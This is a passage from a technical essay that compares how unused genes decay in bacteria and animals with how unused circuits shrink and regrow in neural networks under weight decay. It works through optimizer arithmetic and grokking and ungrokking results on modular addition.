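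The two explanations predict different timing for the losses. Between generations 15,000 and 20,000, the populations adapted to glucose only about a tenth as fast as in the first 5,000. If the mutations behind this adaptation also caused the losses, most losses should come early. Many of the 12 populations should also lose the same abilities, because all were adapting to the same conditions.

Mutation accumulation should instead proceed at a steady rate. If harmless mutations arise at rate u per genome, a population of N cells produces Nu of them per generation. Each has a chance of 1/N of taking over, so the rate at which they become established is

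Nu × 1/N = u

whatever the size of the population. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, puts the ancestor's mutation rate at about one per thousand genomes per generation. A lineage would thus collect about 2 mutations in 2,000 generations and about 50 in 50,000, and they would damage different abilities in different populations.

Some populations provided a further test because they had lost the ability to repair certain copying errors, which raised their mutation rate about 100-fold. These "mutators" should lose many more abilities than the other populations if mutation accumulation causes the losses, but about the same number if pleiotropy does, provided they adapt to glucose at a similar speed. After 20,000 generations, the mutators' fitness on glucose was not significantly higher than that of the other populations.

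Cooper measured the abilities on plates with a dye that changes color as cells respire. Of 64 food compounds with reliable readings, 9 showed a decline shared across the populations by generation 2,000 and 16 by generation 10,000. That number had not risen further by generation 20,000. Three populations had been mutators for most of that time, but their range of foods was not significantly narrower. These results favored pleiotropy, and the loss of ribose use was especially good evidence for it. All 12 populations had stopped using ribose by generation 2,000. A mobile piece of DNA made the ribose genes unusually prone to deletion, and losing them slightly improved growth on glucose.

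### Measuring growth instead

The dye test was unreliable. When Leiby and Marx repeated it in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (2014), it showed a decline even on glucose, although the populations' competitive fitness on glucose had risen by about 70% by generation 20,000. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and compound, the cells respired without growing. Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly, in shaken cultures closer to the conditions in which the bacteria had evolved. The table counts how often a strain grew faster or slower on a compound than its ancestor did. The counts for strains with a normal mutation rate at generation 20,000, and for mutators at generation 50,000, were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

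| Generation | Mutation rate | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 20,000 | Normal | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 | High | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 | Normal | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | High | 39 | 115 |

At generation 20,000, gains outnumbered losses, even though Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen compounds on which the dye test had shown declines. By generation 50,000, five of the seven mutator strains grew more slowly on nearly every alternative compound, while strains with a normal mutation rate still had more gains than losses. Mutation accumulation predicts this pattern, which took about 25 years of daily transfers to appear.

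Pleiotropy still explains some losses, including the loss of the ability to use ribose. Leiby and Marx note that it could damage different abilities in different populations, since the populations acquired different helpful mutations. They say that only testing the mutations one at a time could show which process caused a particular loss. Some of the "unused" abilities may have been in use. *E. coli* releases acetate as it grows, and the populations improved at living on acetate more consistently than on any other alternative food. Cooper accepted in 2014 that mutation accumulation had made the mutators into specialists, but still attributed the early losses to pleiotropy.

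Selection in bacteria can act on the burden of a single gene, but many of these genes probably burdened the cell very little, which would explain why mutation caused so much of the loss. Glucose suppresses genes for using other foods, and *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* reports that *E. coli* proteins with no measurable benefit on glucose tend to be scarce, with a median of 13 parts per million of protein. Removing one of these might save about a hundred-thousandth of the cell's resources. An advantage of that size is well above the 1/N threshold, so selection can eventually remove the gene, but this can take much longer than an experiment lasts. The ratio of mutants to ordinary cells grows as e^(st), so in 50,000 generations it rises only about 1.6-fold.

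### Switched off, broken or deleted

Switching a gene off stops the cell from making its RNA and protein but leaves the DNA sequence unchanged. In a bacterium, this saves more than 99% of the energy an average gene requires. In sterile yeast with a broken *STE7*, most of the mating genes are switched off in this way. They are intact but no longer receive the signal that activates them, so one mutation that restores the signal could reactivate many of them at once. Some of the pheromone-resistant mutants acquired further mutations that partly restored mating.

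Breaking a gene changes its sequence so that the product no longer works, but this doesn't necessarily save energy, since the cell may keep making the useless protein. A large bacterial population can easily repair a single wrong base. Given the ancestor's mutation rate and a genome of 4.6 million bases, a particular base changes about twice in 10 billion copyings. Among 500 million cells, that base changes about once every ten generations, and perhaps a third of these changes restore the original. If the lost ability has become useful again, the repaired cell's descendants can spread. A gene with two faults is much harder to repair if fixing only one brings no benefit, because both repairs then have to end up in the same cell by chance.

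A gene can also be only partly broken. Leiby and Marx suspected that many mutations in the mutators had made proteins less stable, so they lowered the temperature from 37 to 30°C, which is gentler on unstable proteins. Growth returned in 35 of the 61 cases where a mutator had stopped growing on a compound, compared with 6 of 23 cases for the other strains. Apparently, at least some of the mutators' damaged genes could still produce a working protein at the lower temperature.

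Deleting a gene saves the energy still spent copying its DNA, but it also removes the information needed to repair the gene. A population that has deleted its ribose genes can regain the ability to use ribose only by acquiring genes from another organism or evolving a new way to use it. Selection is more likely to cause such deletions in bacteria than in animals. *The Costs of Cellular Features* calculates that selection in fast-growing bacteria can remove useless stretches of DNA as short as ten bases. In a large animal cell, even 100,000 extra bases use only about a millionth of the energy budget, which is below the threshold at which selection can act in humans. Broken genes can therefore remain in animal genomes for millions of years, collecting further mutations.

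### How long a silent gene stays repairable

Dollo's law is the idea that lost traits never return. Forni and colleagues describe it as saying that a complex trait is very unlikely to reappear in exactly its ancestral form, because evolution would have to retrace the steps that first produced it. In 1994, Charles Marshall, Elizabeth Raff and Rudolf Raff estimated how quickly the genetic information for such a return disappears. They found a significant chance of reactivating a gene that had been silent for 0.5 to 6 million years. Beyond 10 million years, they considered it practically impossible unless some other use had kept the gene intact.

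A simple calculation shows why the limit falls in this range. Suppose each base of a silent gene changes twice per billion years, the gene has 1,000 bases, and one change in three ruins it. Ruinous changes then arrive at a rate k of about 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ per year, and the chance that the gene has escaped them all after t years is

P = e^(−kt)

By this estimate, an unused gene has a 51% chance of still being intact after 1 million years, 2% after 6 million and 0.1% after 10 million. A trait that needs ten such genes has about a 0.1% chance of keeping them all intact for 1 million years. How long unused genes last also depends on the mutation rate, which is why *E. coli* mutators could lose abilities within decades.

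Mammals without enamel fit the estimate well. *Molecular Tooth Decay* discusses a study in which Meredith and colleagues compared two mutation rates in the enamel gene *ENAM*, one for mutations that change the protein and one for mutations that don't. The ratio of the first to the second was 0.51 where the gene still worked, a sign that selection was removing harmful changes. It was 1.02 where the gene was broken, about what mutation alone would produce. No lineage in the study regained enamel after the gene had decayed.

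At least one gene seems to have started working again after a longer period of inactivity. *IRGM* belongs to a family of genes that helps mammals resist invading microbes. According to the University of Washington, it appears to have stopped working in the common ancestor of Old World and New World monkeys and started again more than 10 million years later, in the common ancestor of humans and great apes. The revival seems to have coincided with the insertion of a retrovirus into the genome. One exception doesn't overturn the estimate, because a genome contains thousands of dead genes and even a one-in-a-thousand event will occasionally happen.

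Frogs provide a better-documented challenge at the level of a whole trait. Carleton University's *backpedalling on backwards evolution* describes how John Wiens combined genetic data from 170 amphibian species with dates from fossils. The results suggest that frogs lost their lower teeth more than 230 million years ago and that one species, Guenther's marsupial frog, regained them within the last 17 million years. Many other reported reversals lack such dates, according to *The Gastric Phenotype in the Cypriniform Loaches*. The alternative explanation for this frog is that its ancestors never lost their lower teeth, in which case many other frog lineages must have lost theirs separately. If the teeth did return, selection could have kept the genes for building them working, because many frogs still have teeth in the upper jaw. Evolution would then only have had to switch those genes on again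 in the lower jaw. A return after so long would look impossible if the genes had been idle throughout.

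## A worked example: one unrewarded circuit under L2 and L1 penalties

How long an unused gene stays repairable depends mainly on the mutation rate. For an unrewarded circuit under weight decay, it depends on the learning rate and the strength of the penalty, both of which an engineer chooses. A circuit of one or two weights can be solved by hand. Such a model leaves out most of what happens in a real network, but it gives half-lives, thresholds and regrowth times to compare with the experiments.

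### How fast an idle weight shrinks

Suppose no training example activates the circuit, so the training loss has no gradient on its weights. Decoupled decay, which acts on the weight separately from the gradient, multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step. After t steps

w(t) = w(0) · (1 − ηλ)^t ≈ w(0) · e^(−ηλt)

and the weight halves every ln 2/(ηλ) steps. The half-life differs enormously between common kinds of training.

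| Learning rate η | Decay λ | Half-life in steps | Similar kind of training |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 693 | Small networks learning modular arithmetic |
| 0.0003 | 0.1 | about 23,000 | Pretraining a language model |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | about 6.9 million | Fine-tuning a finished model |

Experiments on modular arithmetic often run for tens of thousands of steps, so an idle weight halves dozens of times and almost nothing remains.

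Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, describe λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports pretraining runs of 170,000 steps with the settings in the middle row. At a constant learning rate, a weight idle for an entire run would go through about seven half-lives and end at 0.6% of its original size.

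The learning rate usually changes during a run, however. The total shrinkage then depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps:

w(t) = w(0) · e^(−λ(η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₜ))

*Straight to Zero* (2025) argues for lowering the learning rate linearly to zero. That schedule halves the sum of the learning rates, so the same weight would keep about 8% of its size. A circuit that loses its reward late in the run, when the learning rate is already low, hardly shrinks.

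Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a narrower set of examples. With the settings in the bottom row, 10,000 steps shrink an idle weight by only 0.1%, so if a behavior disappears during such a run, decoupled decay is not the reason.

Decay acts on useful circuits at the same rate as on unrewarded ones. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) shows that each weight is in effect a weighted average of all its past updates, and each update's contribution fades over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. A useful circuit persists because new updates keep replacing the ones that fade. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a related result for a wide class of losses. When λ is small, training first fits the data almost as if there were no decay, and then, after a time proportional to 1/λ, the weights drift toward smaller values that fit the data equally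 well.

An L1 penalty subtracts ηλ from the size of every weight at each step, so an idle weight reaches zero after |w(0)|/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, a weight of 0.02 takes 2,000 steps and a weight of 0.2 takes 20,000. (The program has to stop the subtraction at zero, or the weight would keep jumping back and forth across it.)

L1 also distorts the pattern of weights as it shrinks them toward zero. Suppose a circuit has weights 4, −2 and 6. After L1 has reduced each weight's magnitude by 2, they are 2, 0 and 4, and rescaling cannot restore the middle weight.

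### Coupled and decoupled decay under Adam

The half-lives above hold for decoupled decay. With coupled decay, the half-life depends on the optimizer and can differ by a factor of thousands.

Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers, keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It then moves the weight by

change in w = −η · m/√v

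with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients steps about as large as those of weights with large gradients, provided the gradients are equally consistent in direction.

Coupled decay adds λw to the gradient before Adam computes these averages. On an idle weight, λw is the entire gradient. The average m is then about λw and √v is about λ|w|, so λ cancels and the weight moves toward zero by about η per step. On idle weights, Adam therefore makes an L2 penalty act almost like an L1 penalty. A weight of 0.02 at η = 0.00001 reaches zero in about 2,000 steps, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001. Decoupled decay with λ = 0.01 would need 6.9 million steps to halve it.

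The figure of 2,000 steps assumes that v keeps up with the shrinking weight. It does if v averages over only about 20 steps, as in *Lost in Backpropagation*. Adam's default setting averages over about 1,000 steps, so v still reflects the weight's earlier, larger size, which makes the steps smaller than η. In a numerical solution for that setting, about a quarter of the weight remains after 2,000 steps and 1% after 4,000. The weight still becomes extremely small eventually. In *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks*, Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) ran Adam with the penalty as essentially the only gradient, and a weight fell from 0.2 to around 10⁻¹⁰, where it began to oscillate.

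Coupled decay shrinks a weight this fast only if the training data produce almost no gradient on it. In the example, with λ = 0.01, the penalty's gradient is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If the training data produce fluctuating gradients with a typical size of 0.01, √v is about 0.01 and the penalty moves the weight by only 2% of η per step. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found that a similar balance between a neuron's gradient and its decay determines which neurons a trained network still uses.

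Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, drew attention to the difference when common software libraries were calling the coupled version "weight decay". They proved that for optimizers like Adam, no choice of L2 penalty reproduces decoupled decay. Their AdamW optimizer applies the decay outside the rescaling, so it shrinks all weights at the same relative rate. It reduced test error on image recognition by about 15% compared with Adam and an L2 penalty. Their version left the base learning rate out of the decay step. Han and colleagues instead multiply λ by the learning rate, and the half-lives above assume this form.

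Readers can therefore infer little from a published value of λ about what happens to an idle circuit unless the paper also gives the learning rate and the kind of decay.

### When the reward covers the cost

So far the circuit has had no reward. Often the reward only becomes smaller, for instance because multiplication now appears in one training example out of a thousand. Let s be the strength of this reward. If the loss is an average over examples, s falls in proportion to the share of examples that use the circuit.

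Start with a circuit of one weight that does its job perfectly at w = 1. Training with an L2 penalty minimizes

(s/2)(1 − w)² + (λ/2)w²

The slope of this expression is −s(1 − w) + λw, and setting it to zero gives

w = s/(s + λ)

However small the reward, the best weight is never exactly zero.

Most circuits pass a signal through several weights in a row. With two weights a and b, the strength of the circuit is their product, and training minimizes

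(s/2)(1 − ab)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²)

Setting both slopes to zero gives s(1 − ab)b = λa and s(1 − ab)a = λb. Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b shows that a² = b². A solution other than zero then requires s(1 − ab) = λ, so

ab = 1 − λ/s if s is greater than λ, and ab = 0 otherwise

The table compares the two circuits for λ = 0.1.

| Reward s | Strength with one weight | Strength with two weights |
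|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 |

The threshold appears because the two circuits are penalized differently near zero. A single weight of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 · λ/2 to the loss. Two weights with a product of 0.01 add at least 0.01 · λ, the amount when each weight is 0.1. In general, a pair with strength p adds at least λp, which is the L1 penalty on a single weight of size p. The minimum penalty therefore rises by λ per unit of strength even near zero, and a reward below λ per unit of strength cannot offset it.

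*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) derives both formulas for a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs. In the simplest case, where the input is one number x, the reward s is x². The formula with no threshold applies when the penalty is on the product of the two weights, and the formula with a threshold applies when the penalty is on each weight separately, as in ordinary weight decay. In larger networks of this kind, penalizing each weight separately removes every direction of variation in the data whose strength is below λ and only shrinks the stronger ones.

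The threshold determines whether the circuit's strength eventually falls to zero, but not how long that takes. With no reward, the best strength for a two-weight circuit is exactly zero, but its weights still shrink by only half each half-life. If a small reward remains, the weights shrink more slowly, at a rate proportional to λ − s once the circuit is weak. If s is just below λ, the circuit could outlast any realistic training run, even though the penalty would eventually remove it. The formulas assume that the optimizer doesn't rescale the gradients, so the threshold is different under Adam.

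### How long regrowth takes

Suppose the training data start rewarding the circuit again, with s = 1. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case for two weights without decay. If a and b are equal, their product p grows as

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

where one unit of time is 1/η steps of plain gradient descent. Growth is slow at first because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Integrating the equation gives the time to reach half of full strength:

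time = (1/2) · ln((1 − p)/p)

This is about 2.3 for a starting strength of 0.01 and 6.9 for 0.000001, or 2,300 and 6,900 steps at η = 0.001. A circuit that starts 10,000 times weaker takes only three times as long to return.

The formula also relates regrowth time to decay time. T steps of decoupled decay shrink each weight to e^(−ηλT) of its original size and the product to e^(−2ηλT). The formula then gives a regrowth time of about ηλT units, or λT steps. With λ = 0.1, a circuit that has decayed for 170,000 steps needs about 17,000 to return. If decay continues during regrowth, the time is closer to λT/(s − λ), or about 19,000 steps. Regrowth is usually faster than decay because the reward is stronger than the penalty.

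Whether the regrown circuit shows savings in a relearning test depends on the comparison network. A new network with random starting weights of 0.1 has a p of 0.01 and takes 2.3 units to learn. After 170,000 steps of decay at the pretraining settings, the old circuit takes 5.1 units, more than twice as long, so by this comparison it is erased. But a properly matched network has gone through the same 170,000 steps without the ability, and its idle random weights have shrunk by the same factor. It needs 2.3 + 5.1 = 7.4 units, which gives the old circuit savings of about 0.3. In this noiseless model, L2 decay alone never quite erases a circuit relative to a matched network, because it shrinks the old pattern and the matched network's random weights equally.

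An optimizer like Adam changes these times. If the gradient is consistent, Adam's steps stay close to η even when the gradient is tiny. Both weights would therefore grow from almost nothing to 0.7 in about 0.7/η steps, or 700 steps at η = 0.001, almost regardless of how far the circuit had shrunk. This might help explain why strong decay doesn't make real networks learn slowly. Han and colleagues pretrained language models with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on new tasks. The models that learned best had a λ of 0.3 or 1.0, well above the default.

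An L1 penalty can set both weights to exactly zero. The gradient on each is then also zero, so gradient descent cannot restart the circuit. This is like a gene with two faults, where repairing only one brings no benefit. If only one weight is zero, it still has a gradient and grows back. Saxe and colleagues note that the point where both are zero is unstable, so a small disturbance is normally enough to restart growth.

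With three weights in a row, even that may not work. Suppose all three equal x. The reward pushes each weight up by about sx², while decay pulls it down by λx, so the circuit can regrow only if x is greater than about λ/s. With s = 1 and λ = 0.1, each weight must exceed 0.1, which means the circuit's strength must exceed 0.001. Below that, the circuit keeps shrinking even though the training data reward it. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) proved in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* that in linear networks with three or more layers of weights, decay always makes zero a local minimum, so training pulls sufficiently small weights back to zero. The same arithmetic applies to the recessive blindness gene in a cave with immigration, which spreads only once it is already common enough.

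### Noise, shared weights and normalization

The model has assumed that only the penalty moves an idle weight. In practice, training computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Some examples may push the weight up and others down, so that the pushes cancel on average but not at every step. If this noise has variance σ², the weight's own variance settles where the noise adds as much as decay removes:

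variance = (1 − ηλ)² · variance + η²σ²

which gives a variance of about ησ²/(2λ). Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived the corresponding result for AdamW, where the rescaling makes σ about 1. At the pretraining settings, the typical size of a weight that receives only noise is about 0.04. It will not decay to zero, however long training continues.

The old pattern keeps fading despite the noise. If a weight started at the same typical size of 0.04, then after about 12,000 steps, or half of one half-life, the noise is as large as what remains of the old value. A whole circuit remains recognizable for longer because noise partly averages out over many weights. For a circuit of 1,000 such weights, the old pattern stands out from the noise until about 115,000 steps. After that, the network is in much the same position as one that never had the circuit, and the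 circuit would count as erased under the relearning test.

Noise is the closest counterpart to mutation accumulation. Random changes build up because no reward corrects them, and they destroy the pattern even with no penalty. Without decay, the noise in a weight grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, observed this kind of loss in transformers. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then continued training on sentences that used only half of its rules. The networks soon stopped producing the omitted rules but continued to interpret them correctly in given text for far longer. Tripling the learning rate η made the loss of production come about three times sooner and the loss of interpretation about nine times sooner, as expected if a steady gradient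 causes the first and noise causes the second. Over t steps, a steady gradient moves a weight in proportion to ηt, while Adam's noisy steps move it in proportion to η√t. The time needed to move a weight a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a steady gradient and 1/η² for noise.

The main runs used no weight decay. When Luo and colleagues added decoupled decay, the networks stopped producing the deleted rules as quickly as before. They lost the ability to interpret those rules after about 1/(ηλ) steps if noise alone would have taken longer to erase it. Otherwise, they lost it only slightly earlier than without decay. Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights, instead of from zero, had the opposite effect and could preserve the ability throughout.

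A relearning test compared just one network with a newly initialized one. Between the two stages of forgetting, the network relearned all but the lowest-level rules faster than the new network learned them. By the end, it was faster only on the rules at the top of the grammar. Part of the delay arose because further training had kept making the deleted rules less probable, and relearning first had to undo that. Lost patterns don't explain this part, since relearning slowed down even while the old rules were still readable inside the network.

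Shared weights correspond to pleiotropy. If a rewarded task also uses a and holds it at 1, only b decays. When the circuit is rewarded again, b grows at a rate of 1 − b. It reaches one half in 0.69 units of time even from exactly zero, ten times faster than a circuit whose two weights have both shrunk to 0.001. The vitamin C pathway is in a similar state, since its last gene is broken but other parts of metabolism keep the earlier ones intact. A relearning test may still show no savings, because a matched network trained on the same rewarded task would also have a at 1 and would learn just as fast.

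Sharing a weight can also destroy a circuit. If the rewarded task works better with a at −0.5, gradient descent moves it there and overwrites the old value. With a reward of s = 1 and λ = 0.1, this is about ten times as fast as decay would shrink the weight. Circuits can also interact by competing to do the same job, as they do in modular addition.

Normalization layers, which have no obvious counterpart in the biological cases, rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights before such a layer by 0.01 leaves the output unchanged. Kosson and colleagues credit Van Laarhoven with showing in 2017 that weight decay therefore doesn't limit such a network in the way its inventors intended. If the circuit with weights 4, −2 and 6 feeds into its own normalization layer, shrinking the weights to 0.04, −0.02 and 0.06 doesn't weaken the circuit.

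The shrinkage does make the circuit easier to scramble. Halving the weights doubles their gradients, and a change of a given size turns smaller weights further from their old direction. Under plain gradient descent, the same noise therefore turns the circuit about four times as far per step. Kosson and colleagues calculate that under AdamW, noise and decay eventually balance at a turn of about √(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)) radians per step, where β is the share of the old average m that the optimizer keeps at each step. At the pretraining settings, with β = 0.9, this is about 0.1 degrees. Because m changes slowly, successive turns point in similar directions and add up to about one radian in 17,000 steps. Noise would therefore scramble the pattern in roughly the time that decay would otherwise have taken to shrink it.

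How much shrinkage a normalization layer cancels depends on its type. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports that the work introducing AdamC, a version of AdamW with a corrected decay, counts every linear layer except the last as normalized. But layer normalization, which is common in language models, only cancels changes that scale a whole layer together, while some other methods normalize each neuron separately. If most of the layer is still in use and keeps its size, an idle circuit in a few of its neurons still shrinks relative to the rest.

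## Modular addition: how memorization is cleaned up and how the change reverses

In addition modulo 113, the count returns to zero after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and a network can either memorize the answers in its training set or learn a rule that also works for the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that small networks trained on tasks like this can memorize first and learn the rule later. They fit the training examples early, but do no better than chance on unseen ones for a long time before reaching perfect accuracy.

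Weight decay appears to remove the memorized solution once the rule makes it unnecessary. Researchers know how the network implements the rule, so they can observe one circuit replacing another instead of inferring the change from the network's answers.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network adds. They used a single-layer version of the transformer, the kind of network behind language models. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Every step used all the training pairs.

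The network turns each number into an angle. For some whole number k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. Its middle layers combine the angles for a and b using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The output layer then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The correct answer scores 1 and all others score less. A single k would separate the correct answer from the others poorly, because the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. A wrong answer that scores almost 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

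The researchers tested this account by deleting parts of the model's output. Deleting any one key frequency raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the remaining output from outside the rotation circuit was slightly harmful.

### What disappears during cleanup

Nanda and colleagues defined two measures to identify which circuit produces the right answers, since the training loss can't show this. Restricted loss measures how well the network does when only the key frequencies are kept in its output. Excluded loss measures how well it still answers its training questions when those frequencies are removed. A network that relies on memorization should have a low excluded loss, because memorized answers are spread over many frequencies.

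During the first 1,400 steps, the network was memorizing, and training loss and excluded loss both fell while restricted loss stayed high. From step 1,400 to 9,400, the rotation circuit was forming and the network was coming to depend on it. Training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. During cleanup, from step 9,400 to 14,000, test loss dropped suddenly, the sum of squared weights fell sharply, and the input and output weights became concentrated on a few frequencies.

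Excluded loss had already leveled off when cleanup began, so the network had by then lost most of its ability to answer training questions without the rotation circuit. Cleanup seems to have removed remnants that no longer helped on the training pairs but still interfered with answers to other questions. The length of cleanup roughly fits this explanation, since at these settings an idle weight halves every 693 steps and would shrink to 1% of its size in 4,600 steps.

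*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the inside of networks, still describes grokking in these terms. But nobody has identified the memorizing circuit. Nanda and colleagues inferred its removal from changes outside the key frequencies. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind later subtracted the rotation circuit's contribution from the output and counted the rest as memorization. They warn that this underestimates memorization, since both circuits raise the correct answer's score on training pairs and the subtraction attributes some of the memorizing circuit's contribution to the rotation circuit.

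By this measure, memorization in one network contributed almost nothing to the scores of correct answers after about step 4,000. Test loss kept falling after that, probably because memorization was still adding to the scores of wrong answers on unseen questions.

In the network that Nanda and colleagues examined, the weights that read in the numbers still had a sixth strong frequency after cleanup, though the later layers hardly used it. This frequency probably served some function that the analysis missed. If those weights had been idle from the end of cleanup to the end of training, 26,000 steps later, decay would have shrunk them by a factor of about 200 billion.

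A network's output can fail to show an ability that has recently formed, as well as one that has survived. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and repeatedly fitted a separate output layer to their internal features, using only the training pairs. The separate layer answered 90% of unseen questions correctly more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output did. During that period, the network got every training question right and its training loss varied by less than 8%.

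### The price of a correct answer

Both circuits answer the training questions correctly, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why training replaces one with the other. Varma and colleagues explain the replacement by efficiency. One circuit is more efficient than another if it can give the correct answer the same score with smaller weights. The usual loss for such tasks keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, even when every answer is already right. Greater confidence requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training can therefore lower the sum of the loss and the penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

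Memorization should become less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store each new pair. The rotation circuit handles new pairs without extra weight. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which leave no rule to learn, and others on so many pairs that rotation produced more than 95% of the output. As the number of pairs rose, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, while the rotating networks did not. The trends were clear, although results varied a lot between random starts and the most efficient memorizing networks beat the rotating ones.

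There must then be a critical training set size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Weight decay favors rotation above that size and memorization below it.

### Whether the loser keeps anything

A theorem in the same paper (Theorem D.4) predicts how much of the less efficient circuit survives. It treats each circuit as a fixed table of answers with an adjustable strength w. Let P be the norm of the circuit's weights, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares, when its strength is 1. The number κ describes how output grows with the weights: multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ. In a simple network, κ is the number of layers. A circuit of strength w then has a norm of w^(1/κ) · P, and the L2 penalty on it is

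(λ/2) · P² · w^(2/κ)

The theorem assumes that both circuits give identical output on the training pairs, so the training loss depends only on the sum of their strengths. Moving a little strength from one to the other changes only the penalty. Training has reached the best division when no such move lowers it. One more unit of strength adds

(λ/κ) · P² · w^(2/κ − 1)

to the penalty. If κ is less than 2, this extra cost is close to zero for a very weak circuit, so it always pays to leave the less efficient circuit some strength. Setting the extra cost equal for both circuits gives

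w proportional to P^(−2κ/(2 − κ))

If κ is exactly 2, each added unit of strength increases the penalty by the same amount however strong the circuit already is, so all the strength goes to the circuit with the smaller P. Above 2, the penalty per unit of strength falls as a circuit grows, so the total penalty is again lowest when one circuit has all the strength.

Varma and colleagues simulated a generalizing circuit with norm 1 and a memorizing circuit with norm 2, using a κ of 1.2. The exponent is then −3, so at the best division the memorizing circuit keeps one eighth of the generalizing circuit's strength. The table shows how this share depends on κ for the same two norms.

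| κ | Loser's strength relative to the winner's |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1/4 |
| 1.2 | 1/8 |
| 1.5 | 1/64 |
| 1.8 | about 1/260,000 |
| 2 or more | 0 |

The one-weight and two-weight circuits from earlier correspond to κ = 1 and κ = 2. In those examples too, the one-weight circuit never quite reached zero, while the two-weight circuit did once its reward fell below the penalty. An L1 penalty is harsher and, by the theorem, reduces the losing circuit to exactly zero whenever κ is at least 1.

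The theorem does not establish that memorization in a transformer ends at zero, although a literal reading predicts this because a transformer has more than two layers of weights. The theorem assumes that circuits can only become stronger or weaker, but real circuits share weights and can change their form. It also describes the point of lowest loss without saying how long training takes to reach it. Some trained networks did end up with a mixture of both circuits, as one would expect for κ below 2.

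Perfect test accuracy doesn't show that the memorizing circuit is gone. In the simulation, this circuit gives confident wrong answers to unseen questions. At one eighth of the generalizing circuit's strength, it is too weak to override the correct answer, so the network would score 100% with a substantial piece of the memorizing circuit still in place.

In the simulation, grokking occurred only when the generalizing circuit was more efficient than the memorizing circuit but slower to learn. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient, with a norm of 4, it never grew. When both circuits learned equally fast, the network generalized without a delay.

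### Ungrokking

If efficiency determines which circuit a network uses, shrinking the training set should reverse the result. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training on a small subset. One set of runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten networks at each size. The networks still answered every remaining training question correctly. Accuracy on the questions removed from training stayed high if the subset was large enough, fell close to zero if it was small, and settled in between at intermediate sizes. Varma and colleagues call this loss of accuracy ungrokking, and they also found it in many of nine other tasks.

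The fall was sharp and happened at the same subset size regardless of how strong the decay was. The theorem explains this, because λ multiplies the penalty on both circuits and so cancels out of the ratio between them. Stronger decay can speed up the change, but it doesn't alter the final division between the circuits.

This independence is good evidence that the rotation circuit did not disappear through disuse. An unused circuit would decay at the same rate whether the network trained on 400 other examples or 4,000, and stronger weight decay would leave less of it after a given time. In ungrokking, every training example still activates the rotation circuit, which still gives the right answer. The circuit weakens because memorizing a few hundred answers takes less weight than computing them. The closest biological counterpart is an organ replaced by another that does the same job with fewer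 resources, rather than an eye that is lost because it has no use in a dark cave.

Ungrokking also differs from the usual kind of forgetting, in which new material displaces the old. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) took a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 and trained it on addition modulo 107. It quickly learned the new task and lost the old one almost at once. Varma and colleagues caused ungrokking by removing old questions, without adding new ones.

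They did not put the missing pairs back to see how fast the rotation circuit would return. Near-zero accuracy alone could mean that the circuit has only shrunk. Across the subset sizes, the ratio between the two circuits' contributions to the correct score changed smoothly over six orders of magnitude, while accuracy changed abruptly. A circuit can therefore stop determining the output well before it is gone.

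### The network's history matters

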